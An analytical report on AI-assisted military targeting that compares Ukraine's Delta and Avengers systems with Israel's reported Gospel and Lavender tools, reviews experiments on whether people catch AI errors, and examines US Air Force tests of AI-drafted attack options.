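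The AI may also examine only a small share of the video. The detection system examines more than 100,000 drone video streams a month, according to a figure from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence cited in *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* (Rozouvan, 2026). Delta carries more than 75,000 streams a day, or over two million a month, according to the ministry's *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit* (2026). If the ministry counts streams the same way in both figures, the AI examines fewer than one in 20.

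In 2024, people reported most of the enemy objects on Ukraine's battlefield map. CSIS wrote that Avengers, a Ukrainian AI system, detected about 12,000 pieces of equipment a week, or some 50,000 a month, while military personnel entered more than 600,000 enemy objects a month. Even if every detection had become a map entry, the AI would have supplied less than a tenth of the total.

In the final moments of some attacks, computer vision also keeps a drone locked on its target when jamming weakens the control signal. Andreasen reports that experienced pilots often prefer to steer by hand because they hit more often that way. A better model would improve automated tracking, but he warns that a drone can track perfectly and still go to the wrong place if the coordinates are old or somebody misidentified the target.

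### Permission and results

Commanders vary in how far down they delegate authority. Andreasen saw Ukrainian commanders pass it to the lowest level able to act, while still setting priorities, boundaries and restrictions. Headquarters could watch and redirect a strike but did not have to relay every request. Andreasen is also an advocate for Delta, and his article urges the US Army to buy it. Euromaidan Press describes a more hierarchical army in which junior officers fear punishment for going against a superior. In a unit like that, an officer could receive a target from Delta within seconds but still have to wait hours for permission to act on it.

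Delta also keeps the history of each target. One officer showed Méheut and Konovalova the entry for a Russian howitzer, which listed when soldiers first saw it, how often they had attacked it and which units had tried. The next unit can avoid repeating a failed tactic or hitting a gun that no longer works. Drone video of equipment also serves as training data for the detection models, and in August 2026 Britain signed an agreement for access to it.

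The ministry's count of confirmed drone strikes nearly doubled from 105,798 in January 2026 to 200,218 in June. The June total is more than 6,600 a day, compared with the more than 2,000 targets a day the ministry reported a year earlier. Part of the increase may come from better reporting. Ukraine replaced two paper forms with digital records in early 2026, and units earn rewards for confirmed hits, which gives them a reason to record every one. The rewards could also encourage units to choose targets that are easy to film. The published totals include no count of strikes on the wrong people or vehicles.

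### The Gospel and the supply of targets

Israel's military had long kept a "target bank", a list of the precise locations of tunnels, buildings and people. People familiar with it told The Washington Post for a 2024 investigation that analysts had to confirm each finding with at least two independent sources. A senior officer and a military lawyer then validated the target. After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, Israeli bombing used up the bank faster than analysts could refill it by hand.

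The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, helped Israel refill its target bank faster. It combined the results of hundreds of algorithms to suggest structures to target, such as tunnels, rocket sites and buildings. One algorithm searched satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide digging. A former officer told the Washington Post that the tools cut a week's work to 30 minutes. An analyst checked each suggestion, and if it passed, a senior officer added it to the bank.

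Human Rights Watch (2024) lists other kinds of building that the Gospel reportedly proposed, including the family homes of suspected militants and civilian "power targets". Current and former intelligence analysts had told reporters that the military struck power targets to shock civilians into pressuring Hamas. If they are right, a strike would hit a civilian building even when the software had identified a power target correctly, and the fault would lie in the category that people had set it to search for.

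Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli military, said analysts used to produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza, while the Gospel, an AI system, produced 100 a day. In November 2023 the military announced that the system had helped it strike 12,000 targets. Both numbers measure output, not how many suggestions analysts rejected or how many of the buildings the software identified correctly.

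Senior commanders may not have known which targets came from software. A former official told the Post that reports to them did not distinguish algorithmic findings from those of human sources. An analyst could open the underlying evidence, but a commander who read only the report had no reason to check some targets more carefully than others.

### How Lavender scored people

Lavender identified people rather than buildings as targets. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with the Hebrew outlet Local Call, draws on accounts from six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and used AI to generate targets. They said the software scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant.

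Human Rights Watch thinks the tool probably uses "positive unlabeled learning". Developers give the algorithm records of people they believe are militants and of a much larger group whose status is unconfirmed. The algorithm learns what the first group has in common and looks for the same traits in the second. Because nobody has confirmed who in the second group is a civilian, it is hard to measure how often the algorithm wrongly flags civilians.

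The traits reportedly included belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant and often changing phones or addresses. The war made frequent changes of phone or address a weaker sign of militancy, since they may have become common across much of the population within a month. In October 2023 Israel ordered more than a million people to leave northern Gaza, and one officer said that Palestinians change phones "all the time" in wartime.

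Other errors came from how people had defined a militant. According to a source who worked with the team that trained Lavender, the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers. The model could learn to flag people who communicated like civil servants. It also wrongly flagged people who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people who had acquired a militant's old phone.

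The officers described a series of decisions that turned these scores into strikes:

- **Who counted as a target.** In earlier wars, only senior figures were candidates for attack at home. After 7 October the army extended this to every member of Hamas's military wing. The list became too long to compile by hand.
- **Trust in the list.** About two weeks into the war, staff checked several hundred of Lavender's selections and judged 90 per cent correct. The army then told officers they could adopt the list without examining the evidence behind each name.
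- **The threshold.** Officers set the score above which a person became a target. On days when they ran short of targets, one said, they attacked at a lower score.
- **The check.** For junior militants, officers confirmed only that the target was a man. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each.
- **The location.** Another program, called "Where's Daddy?", tracked phones and alerted officers when a marked person entered the family home.
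- **Permitted harm.** Two officers said the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. For some senior commanders it allowed more than 100.

The Post's sources described a less uniform process, in which vetting took anywhere from three minutes to five hours. The army normally required two pieces of intelligence produced by people to confirm one of Lavender's predictions, and cut this to one when the war began. One person said that soldiers "sometimes cut all the work" and that at times they checked only whether the target was male. These accounts support +972 Magazine's description of the worst cases but suggest that other targets received a real review. The two investigations may share some sources, so they may not be fully independent.

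### The Israeli military's account

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denies most of this. In its explanation of both systems (IDF, 2024, last updated in October 2026), the IDF says an intelligence analyst must identify every target and an authorised intelligence officer must approve it. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, after considering legal advice and the harm to civilians. According to the IDF, the Gospel suggests objects for an analyst to examine, Lavender is a database that cross-references existing intelligence, and neither may be the sole basis for a target. The IDF also says its rules require an assessment of expected civilian harm for each strike, which contradicts the reports of fixed allowances.

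Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the Israeli academics Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan likewise call the tools a "very preliminary" part of the process.

| Claim | What it rests on | The IDF's position |
|---|---|---|
| A machine-learning tool rated people by their likeness to known militants | A 2023 lecture by an Israeli intelligence commander, and anonymous officers | No AI system tries to predict whether somebody is a terrorist |
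| Lavender marked 37,000 people at its peak | Anonymous officers | The database is not a list of people approved for attack |
| About one in ten was wrong | Anonymous officers | Gives no error rate |
| Some reviews lasted 20 seconds and checked only the target's sex | Anonymous officers, with partial support from the Post's anonymous sources | Analysts must examine each target independently |
| The army allowed 15 to 20 civilian deaths per junior militant | Anonymous officers, and soldiers' testimony to the group Breaking the Silence | Commanders assess each strike individually |

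In a statement The Guardian printed as *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (2024), the IDF denied that any system predicts who is a terrorist. This is the hardest of its denials to accept. In February 2023 the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gave a lecture about a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". He said that his unit ranked the results and set a threshold. Human Rights Watch believes he was describing Lavender or a tool with the same technology. The lecture shows, without relying on anonymous sources, that Israel had such a tool and that it used a score and a threshold. Because the lecture came before the war, it can't show how officers used the scores during the fighting.

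The rest of the dispute arises partly because the IDF describes its written procedures, while the officers describe what they and their colleagues did, and soldiers under pressure can depart from procedure. Records of how long analysts spent on each suggestion and how many they rejected would help settle the matter, but the IDF's account includes neither, even after the 2026 update. A peer-reviewed Danish study, Trabucco and Larsen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control*, describes Lavender as identifying combatants from patterns of behaviour, which is closer to the officers' version. But the study draws on interviews with Danish and American experts, so it adds no new testimony from inside the Israeli system.

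### Thresholds, review time and permitted harm

If the officers are right, commanders greatly changed Lavender's output by changing the threshold for flagging someone as a militant, without changing the model. Suppose 10,000 militants live among 100,000 people. With a strict threshold, the model flags 5,000 people, of whom 500 are not militants, the same one-in-ten error rate as in the reported sample. With a looser threshold, it flags 10,000 people, of whom 3,000 are not militants, so the list doubles in length while the number of mistakes rises sixfold.

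The Lieber Institute concludes from Lavender's 10 per cent error rate and the 37,000 people it marked that the system may have misidentified thousands of civilians. Multiplying the two figures gives 3,700, but this calculation is risky. The 37,000 was a peak, reached when the army was using a broad definition of a Hamas operative. If officers measured the error rate on a sample drawn at a stricter setting, the true number would be higher. They also checked the sample for affiliation with Hamas, so they might have counted a civil defence worker as a correct result. On the other hand, nobody has published how many of the 37,000 Israel attacked.

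The length of the list also limited the time for review. Checking 37,000 names for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours of work. About 300 soldiers, the number the Post reported at the target centre, could finish that in less than an hour. At five hours per name, they would need more than 50 days of 12-hour shifts with no other duties. Once commanders decided to pursue tens of thousands of junior members quickly, they could not give each one a long review without many more analysts.

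The number of bystander deaths a force permits can matter more than the accuracy of its targeting model. In a hypothetical case, a force strikes 1,000 homes from a list that is 90 per cent correct, and each strike kills an average of five bystanders, far fewer than the reported limit. The strikes kill 100 misidentified people and 5,000 bystanders. A perfect model would spare the 100, but 5,000 bystanders would still die if the force struck 1,000 homes. Keeping the original model but adding a rule that reduced the average to one bystander per strike would cut these deaths from 5,100 to 1,100.

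The result depends on striking targets at home. If the targets were alone in a field, nearly all civilian deaths would come from misidentification, and a better model or check would prevent most of them.

A limit on civilian deaths also works only if the estimate of civilians present is accurate. According to the Post, Israeli software used drone footage and phone connections to nearby masts to estimate how many civilians were in an area. Human Rights Watch warns that phones are a poor guide to where people are, especially after Israel cut off Gaza's electricity and many people could not charge them. If a building holds 30 people and the software counts 10, a commander with a limit of 15 could approve the strike.

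The model also mattered, because without software that could rank the population, the army would have found it much harder to carry out its decision to target every member. The officers said the army turned to automation because nobody had tracked junior members before the war and staff could not identify tens of thousands of them by hand. The model and the rules were complements, in Goldfarb and Lindsay's sense, since automated prediction made a more permissive policy practical.

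### Comparing Ukraine and Gaza

| | Ukraine: Delta | Gaza: anonymous sources | Gaza: the IDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of target | Mostly soldiers and equipment near the front | Buildings, and named people at home | Military objects and members of armed groups |
| Source of data | Live drone video, satellite images, radio intercepts and soldiers' reports | Phone records, social connections, images and other surveillance | Existing intelligence from many sources |
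| Time for review | Not published; 3 to 5 minutes from report to first shots in one battalion | From 20 seconds to 5 hours | Gives no time |
| Who approves | A local commander, where superiors have delegated authority | Intelligence officers, under a general permission to adopt the list | An analyst, an intelligence officer and an operational commander |
| How results feed back | Strike reports and video go into the target's history | Staff treated mistakes "statistically" | Staff regularly update the database and verify its data |

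Avengers and Lavender differ most clearly in how easily people can discover an error. If Avengers labels a tractor as a howitzer, a person can see the mistake in the video before the strike and perhaps afterwards. A picture can't show whether a man in an apartment belongs to Hamas. If the label is wrong, the strike may destroy the evidence of the mistake, and the label could stay in the data. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* found no indication of a process to correct Lavender's model while it was in use.

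A few seconds of review may be enough to recognise a tank in a clear image in Ukraine, but not to examine a person's phone records, family and work in Gaza. Checking that a target is male removes women whom the software marked by mistake, but not men it marked by mistake.

The wars differ in the density of civilians, the weapons, the enemy and the purpose of the software, so comparing them can't show that Ukraine's system is safer or better integrated. A small drone that attacks a vehicle near the front usually endangers fewer bystanders than a bomb on an apartment building, whichever program found the target. Ukraine could also use a scoring system like Lavender, and Israel has its own tools for sending live video to troops.

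Changes within each war are more informative. In Ukraine, artillery crews were already directing fire faster before Avengers existed, which suggests that connecting people saved time without a better detection model. In Gaza, the officers describe Lavender as an auxiliary tool for the first two weeks and close to an order afterwards. If engineers did not change the model in between, the difference came from the commanders' decision. But the fighting, the pressure for targets and the amount of harm permitted were changing in the same weeks, and neither military has published strike records that would separate these causes.

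## Experiments on whether people catch AI errors, 2023–2026

Neither Israel nor Ukraine has published how often its analysts accept wrong suggestions from software. Experimenters can measure this because they decide in advance which advice will be wrong. They look for automation bias, in which people accept a machine's bad advice, and for the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, in which people reject its good advice.

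The largest experiment on a military task used members of the public. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023, published in a journal in 2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge whether pictured aircraft were friendly or hostile. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to answer. They then saw a suggestion from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The experimenters randomized whether the suggestion was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

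People who knew least about AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among people with some knowledge and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. An extra level of difficulty raised the rate by about 3.5 percentage points, and describing the AI as extensively tested raised it by 1.7 points.

Many participants had good reason to take advice and change their answers, however, because they got only 2.65 of five practice pictures right on average, barely better than guessing. The results therefore show how much AI advice influences people, but not how often it misleads them.

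In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) compared the accuracy of people, AI and the two together by pooling 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. To compare unlike tasks, they expressed differences in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people or AI alone by 0.23. When people had to choose among fixed options, that loss was 0.27.

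The result depended on who was better at the task. When people alone beat the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI alone was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's, by 0.54. One team ran the same experiment on several tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

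In the bird task, people raised the AI's accuracy from 73% to 90%, so they must have corrected at least 17 of the 27 errors it made per 100 answers. In the hotel review task, they introduced more errors than they corrected.

These experiments predate current models, and as AI improves, fewer tasks will resemble the bird task. But overall accuracy counts rejecting a valid target and approving an invalid one as equal mistakes, and a commander may not. A reviewer who rejects three valid targets and stops one strike on a school has lowered the team's accuracy score, but may have done what the commander wanted.

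### Experiments with soldiers and cadets

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the aircraft task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier experiment. The comparison used only the easier rounds, in which the picture showed enough to check the advice. Of all these rounds, including those with correct advice, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent and the comparison group in 9.0 per cent. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimate that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it about 8 per cent of the time and the comparison group about 18 per cent.

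The two groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4 and 45.1 per cent of rounds, but those figures are probably too high. The paper describes the count as limited to disagreements with the AI, but it covers 516 rounds for the cadets, almost as many as all the easy rounds in which they should have received AI advice (about 524). The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with them. A cadet who answered correctly, saw the AI give the same answer and kept it would count as having rejected good advice. Including these rounds would also make people look better at resisting bad advice, because someone who had already made the AI's mistake had no right answer to give up.

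Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the source was described as well tested (8.5 per cent against 4.6), and it made little difference whether the source was a person or an AI. The cadets' response is encouraging, because people should rely more on a tool with better evidence behind it. The public hardly responded to the description of testing.

The researchers suggest that West Point's training may explain the cadets' advantage, but the cadets were not randomly assigned to it. They also got 77 per cent of practice pictures right, against 52 per cent for the comparison group, and took part three years later. The cadets still did better after the statistical model adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI. But knowledge of AI did not predict who would follow bad advice, which weakens the case that AI lessons made the difference. CSET recommends examinations for operators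 involved in lethal operations, but this experiment cannot show whether they would help.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) used more realistic equipment. Its researchers built a close replica of an AI system used in targeting and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software. The gap was widest when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The team found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky warns against relying on a single study.

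Officers who prefer human recommendations to those from software may still miss the software's errors. Suppose they approve 80 per cent of the strikes a person recommends and 70 per cent of those software recommends. They trust the software less, but if half of its recommendations are wrong, they are still approving far too many. More detail may also have persuaded participants to approve bad recommendations along with good ones.

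The result and the officers' accounts of approving Lavender's suggestions in 20 seconds could both be true, though they seem to conflict. Participants in the experiment were free to decide for themselves, while the officers said the army had told them they could adopt Lavender's list. Kahn and colleagues likewise blame the organisation rather than individual bias when it instructs staff, through its procedures, to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants.

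In a smaller study, *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment*, 57 computing students did a task similar to an intelligence analyst's work. They judged recommendations about cyber threats and tended to disagree with those labeled as AI.

In an Australian experiment, labels on video had no clear effect in either direction on officer cadets' decisions about whether to shoot. For *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (2026), Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues asked the cadets to act as gunners protecting a patrol. Each cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, which carried a correct label, a wrong label or none, and decided whether to shoot a person who appeared. When the labels made no difference to the first 54 cadets, the researchers blurred the footage and tested 27 more, with the same result.

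The cadets had room to improve. In one set of clips, some of the people carried an oddly shaped camera instead of a rifle. When the label was wrong and the footage clear, the estimated chance of a correct decision in the study's model was 94 per cent for the rifle and 32 per cent for the camera, so most cadets would have shot the person with the camera. Correct labels did not measurably improve the cadets' decisions, but with so few participants, the study could have missed a moderate effect. Many cadets said they stopped trusting the labels after the first wrong one.

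### When the advice is usually right

Radiologists reacted very differently in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. The 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent.

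Experience gave some protection in another medical study. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports that wrong AI feedback reduced accuracy by 9.6 per cent among radiography students and 4.3 per cent among qualified radiographers. The feedback still helped both groups overall, even though the model was poor.

The mammogram result is surprising because automation bias is usually weaker among experts. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. All four tested specialists on tasks within their expertise, while several of the nine used paid online workers with little reason to check the AI's answers. The radiologists were also specialists doing familiar work, but they had just seen the system give ten right answers in a row.

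An AI tool's good record can make its remaining errors harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate tools than with tools whose accuracy varied. A targeting cell could become similarly prone to these errors after using a good model for months.

### Time pressure, fatigue and the order of judgement

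Time pressure makes people lean on AI somewhat more. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), 28 pathologists made estimates, saw the AI's, and could then revise their own. On average, they moved 48% of the way from their first estimate to the AI's without time pressure, and 54% with it. The difference is small, but the time limits in a medical experiment may be gentler than those in a battle.

Extra time to think helps people most when the AI's advice is wrong. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of emergency medicine, describes an earlier experiment in which people saw the AI's prediction at the start. They were more likely to adjust their answers far enough away from a wrong prediction when they had more time.

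Showing the advice first can also save time. In another experiment from the same study, people under time pressure answered faster, with similar accuracy, when they saw the AI's recommendation before making their own judgement. A commander might reasonably choose that order for urgent decisions, but people tend to stay too close to the first figure they see, which psychologists call anchoring. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) tested this with ordinary figures rather than AI advice. Participants who saw the figure before the background information moved 51 per cent of the way from it to the truth, compared with 68 per cent for those who saw it afterwards.

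*When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) models the alternative, in which a person solves the problem before looking at the AI's answer. Combining two independent judgements tends to improve accuracy because their errors partly cancel. Averaging a good estimate with a terrible one can still make it worse, so the paper goes too far in claiming that the method works whatever weight each judgement gets. An analyst who has already seen the label "missile launcher" is no longer giving a fully independent opinion. To give an opinion first, the analyst must study every image properly, which uses up much of the time the software was supposed to save.

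AI advice can also stop people from admitting that they don't know. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants with no money at stake declined to answer 35 per cent of the time without AI advice and 1 per cent of the time with it. Paying participants for accuracy raised the rate with AI advice to only 7 per cent. In targeting, "unknown" is a valuable answer because a drone can then be sent back for another look.

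Higher stakes do not reliably make people more careful. The payments made participants more willing to override the AI, and their accuracy improved. But in *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants with more at stake tended to defer more to wrong advice, although the difference was not statistically significant.

Tired people may also misjudge how well they are doing. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, participants searched for undersea threats with software that pointed out possible targets. The software did not improve detection when participants were alert. When they were tired, their detection did not decline, but they became more confident in their false alarms. A tired operator's stated confidence may therefore mislead a supervisor.

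### Explanations and other changes to the screen

Explanations meant to help people judge an AI's advice often make them accept more of it, whether or not it is right. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that written explanations raised the share of decisions in which people relied on the AI appropriately, by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but did not help people catch errors. In one of these comparisons, participants overrode wrong advice 40.0 per cent of the time without an explanation and 37.7 per cent with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

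*AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, found that written reasoning made people significantly more likely to follow wrong suggestions, while highlighting the relevant passages had no clear effect. People can read written reasoning instead of checking the evidence, whereas highlights direct them back to it.

Other designs did better in *Engaging with AI* (2025), where people followed correct advice more and wrong advice less when the screen showed the AI's confidence or the AI asked them questions. Displaying the AI's past performance probably made people rely on it more even when it was wrong, which fits the mammogram result. But prompts that make users stop and think do not always work. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several in AI-assisted writing and found mostly no statistically significant differences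 in how often people missed errors or doubted good output.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average across their 106 experiments, neither explanations nor confidence displays made a significant difference, though some designs could still help and others hurt. A military buyer would therefore need to test the actual screen with deliberately wrong advice, because a general promise of "explainable AI" is little evidence of how many errors users will catch.

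### How many errors get through

A simple calculation puts the model and the reviewer on the same scale. Suppose that software nominates N targets, a share e of them are wrong, and reviewers catch a share c of the wrong ones. The number of errors that get through is:

N × e × (1 − c)

With 1,000 nominations and an error rate of 2 per cent, 20 are wrong. Careful reviewers who catch 80 per cent of the errors let through 4, and hasty reviewers who catch 30 per cent let through 14. If engineers halve the error rate, hasty reviewers still let through 7, which is more than careful reviewers miss with the worse model, as in the earlier example of the trucks.

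The ranking reverses if the model's error rate falls by a factor of more than 3.5, to below about 0.57 per cent, because the hasty reviewers let through 70 per cent of errors and the careful ones 20 per cent. It also reverses if checking improves only modestly. Halving the error rate achieves as much as raising the catch rate from 30 to 65 per cent. If training raised the catch rate to only 50 per cent, reviewers would let through 10 errors, compared with 7 for the better model.

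To give an idea of realistic catch rates, the table applies the rates from some of the experiments to the same 20 wrong nominations. The tasks differ too much for the groups to be ranked, and the figures for the aircraft task are upper limits because of the counting problem described above.

| Reviewers | Wrong advice caught | Errors let through, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| West Point cadets, aircraft (Kahn and colleagues) | At most 92% | About 2 or more |
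| Young adults, aircraft (Kahn and colleagues) | At most 82% | About 4 or more |
| Very experienced radiologists, mammograms (*Augmentation or erosion?*) | 46% | About 11 |
| People given written explanations (*When Modalities (Dis)Agree*) | 38% | About 12 |
| Inexperienced radiologists, mammograms (*Augmentation or erosion?*) | 20% | About 16 |

Improving the model can also change how well people check it. Suppose reviewers caught 80 per cent of the old model's errors. If the new model makes half as many, but reviewers relax and catch less than 60 per cent of them, more errors get through. Reviewers could also catch a smaller share simply because errors are rarer. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that people missed a larger share of the items they were looking for when those items were rarer. In one experiment, they missed more than half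 when such items made up 10 per cent of the total. Wrong nominations in the example above make up only 2 per cent.

The formula leaves out valid targets that reviewers reject. If the careful reviewers also reject 10 per cent of the 980 valid targets, they prevent 16 mistaken strikes but lose 98 valid ones. A commander who is short of targets may then press them to accept more, which also lowers the catch rate.

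The number of mistaken strikes depends on how many targets are nominated as much as on the error rate and the catch rate. In Shereshevsky's example, a human process finds 100 lawful targets a year and software produces 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. If the error and catch rates stayed the same and the force struck every target its reviewers approved, it would make more than 180 times as many mistaken strikes with the software.

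### When the reviewer and the machine use the same record

Catching an AI error requires some evidence that differs from the evidence that caused it. Suppose a database lists a school as a barracks, and the software nominates the building as a target based on that entry. A conscientious analyst checks the same database, finds the same entry, and approves the target. For that error c is zero, however long the analyst spends checking. An explanation from the software would not help either, because it would cite the same entry.

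If 10 of the 20 wrong nominations come from faulty shared records and reviewers catch 80 per cent of the others, they miss 12 errors, including all 10 from the records. The overall catch rate is then 40 per cent, although the reviewers are as careful as before. The rate falls towards zero as the share of errors from those records grows. A recent image or a call to somebody who knows the building might expose errors from those records.

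The same limit appears in a civilian simulation of payment errors in SNAP, the US food aid programme. In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), the AI could detect only some types of error. Raising its detection rate for those types from 80 to 100 per cent did not help it detect the others. Reviewers could still find some of these during ordinary review of unflagged cases, because they did not rely on the AI's flags.

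Adding reviewers has the same weakness. If an analyst, a lawyer and a commander each caught 30 per cent of errors independently, and any of them could stop a strike, about 34 per cent of errors would get past all three (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), compared with 70 per cent for a single reviewer. That gain disappears for errors in a target folder that all three rely on.

### How far the laboratory resembles a command post

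The Israeli experiments used the equipment and participants most like those of a command post. The cadets' tasks are more like an operator's snap judgement. Someone deciding whether a wing is tapered has all the evidence in one picture, but an officer approving a strike may have to weigh old intelligence, expected civilian harm and the commander's aims.

Wrong advice was also far more common in the laboratory than commanders would probably accept in a working system. It made up 30 per cent of the later mammogram suggestions and about half of the aircraft suggestions. Frequent errors can make people more wary, as they did with the Australian cadets, so command post staff using a more reliable model might catch a smaller share of its errors. Participants in the aircraft task also learned during practice which answers were right, feedback that an analyst in a war may never get.

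In a command post, colleagues, other sensors and people who know the area could expose errors that a lone participant would miss. But command posts also have exhausted staff and superiors who want more targets. The Australian cadets had no such pressure, and several found the 20-second clips too slow. None of these experiments followed a staff through weeks of operations, so the measured catch rates are a poor guide to the rate in any particular war.

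In most of the experiments, participants also saw a suggestion and answered yes or no. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not test errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the software gave no alert. War on the Rocks (2026) describes a related danger in command work, where software can narrow the options before a commander knows that a choice has been made. The commander can't choose a better option that the software never showed. Testing for this danger requires experiments in which the AI drafts the options, as in the US Air Force's DASH series.

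## Air Force tests of AI-generated attack options, 2025–2026

In the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) experiments, software drafts options and air battle managers judge them. Each sprint lasts two weeks and takes place in Las Vegas, in an unclassified office of the Shadow Operations Center–Nellis, an Air Force battle laboratory. The tests use unclassified approximations of real weapons data because getting new software approved for classified networks can take months.

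According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), developers in the second sprint first watched crews work without AI, then built tools and tried them in 45-minute simulations. They often sat beside the battle managers and changed the software in response to their comments. At the end, the organisers compared crews with and without the tools on speed, number of options and quality.

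The Air Force divides command and control into 52 specific choices, and each sprint in 2025 dealt with one part of that scheme. If a missile launcher appeared on the map, tools from the first sprint would list what a commander could do about it within the rules of engagement, and tools from the second would rank the weapons available to destroy it. Tools from the third would build a course of action, a complete option for carrying out a mission. They would add the tankers, jamming aircraft and surveillance aircraft that the attack needed, and work out the timing.

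| Round | Task | Reported speed | Reported quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, April 2025 | List possible actions | Average decision time fell sevenfold | Errors on par with people's |
| DASH-2, July 2025 | Choose a weapon | About 8 seconds for 10 options; people took 16 minutes for 3 | Errors on par with people's; not all options fully workable |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | Build a complete course of action | Under 1 minute; people took about 19 minutes | Best tool's options 97% viable; people's 48% |
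| MASH, May 2026 | All three tasks in sequence | One officer's estimate: five or six taskings in the time of one | No figure published |
| DASH, July 2026 | Position and supply forces, according to the solicitation | No figure published | No figure published |

The tasks, crews and scoring differed, so a speed from one row does not belong with a quality score from another.

### Eight seconds against 16 minutes

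Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force representative on the team that runs DASH, gave the main speed figures for the second sprint and warned that some of the software's options would not work. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of an infrared-guided weapon that the software proposed without allowing for cloud. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) points out that such subtle errors take more expertise to catch than absurd ones.

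Going from 16 minutes to eight seconds is a 120-fold gain in speed. The software also produced more options, so the gain per option is 400-fold, the figure Breaking Defense used. Colonel John Ohlund, the team's director, gave a much lower figure, sixteenfold, in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), but he may have been averaging several companies' tools.

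The eight seconds cover only the drafting. People partly check their own options as they write them, but someone still has to check the machine's options afterward. If a battle manager spent one minute on each of the ten options, the job would take just over ten minutes, about 1.6 times as fast as before. Checking only the top three would make it about five times as fast.

Some of the tools produced more options than anyone could check. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 options for about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. A person reading all of one tool's options in that hour would have less than 0.6 seconds for each. The software also ranked its options, and at that volume the ranking largely determines which ones anybody sees, so a good option ranked 200th would probably go unseen.

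Ohlund said the software made errors about as often as people did. This is consistent with Claude's warning if people's options also had faults. One company's recommendations were valid about 70 per cent of the time, and Ohlund said one correction to its algorithm would have raised this to more than 90 per cent.

### What 97 and 48 per cent measure

*Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), an official Air Force account, reports that in the third sprint 97 per cent of the best tool's courses of action were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48 per cent of those produced by people. Ohlund said the team saw no hallucinations, meaning invented or irrelevant output.

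The Air Force evaluated the options itself and has not published who the judges were, what criteria they used or whether they knew which options came from software. Judges who knew could have been biased for or against the software's options. Viability is also a minimum standard, since a viable plan can still waste scarce missiles or expose a tanker unnecessarily.

The 97 per cent figure is the score of the best of several tools, so the comparison with people is uneven. Suppose seven tools are equally good, each with an 85 per cent chance of producing a viable option, and judges score 30 options from each. The highest of the seven scores would average about 93 per cent by luck alone. Luck would matter much less with thousands of options per tool, but a fair comparison would still compare the best tool with the best crew, or the average tool with the average crew. The Air Force has published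 neither the average tool's score nor the best crew's.

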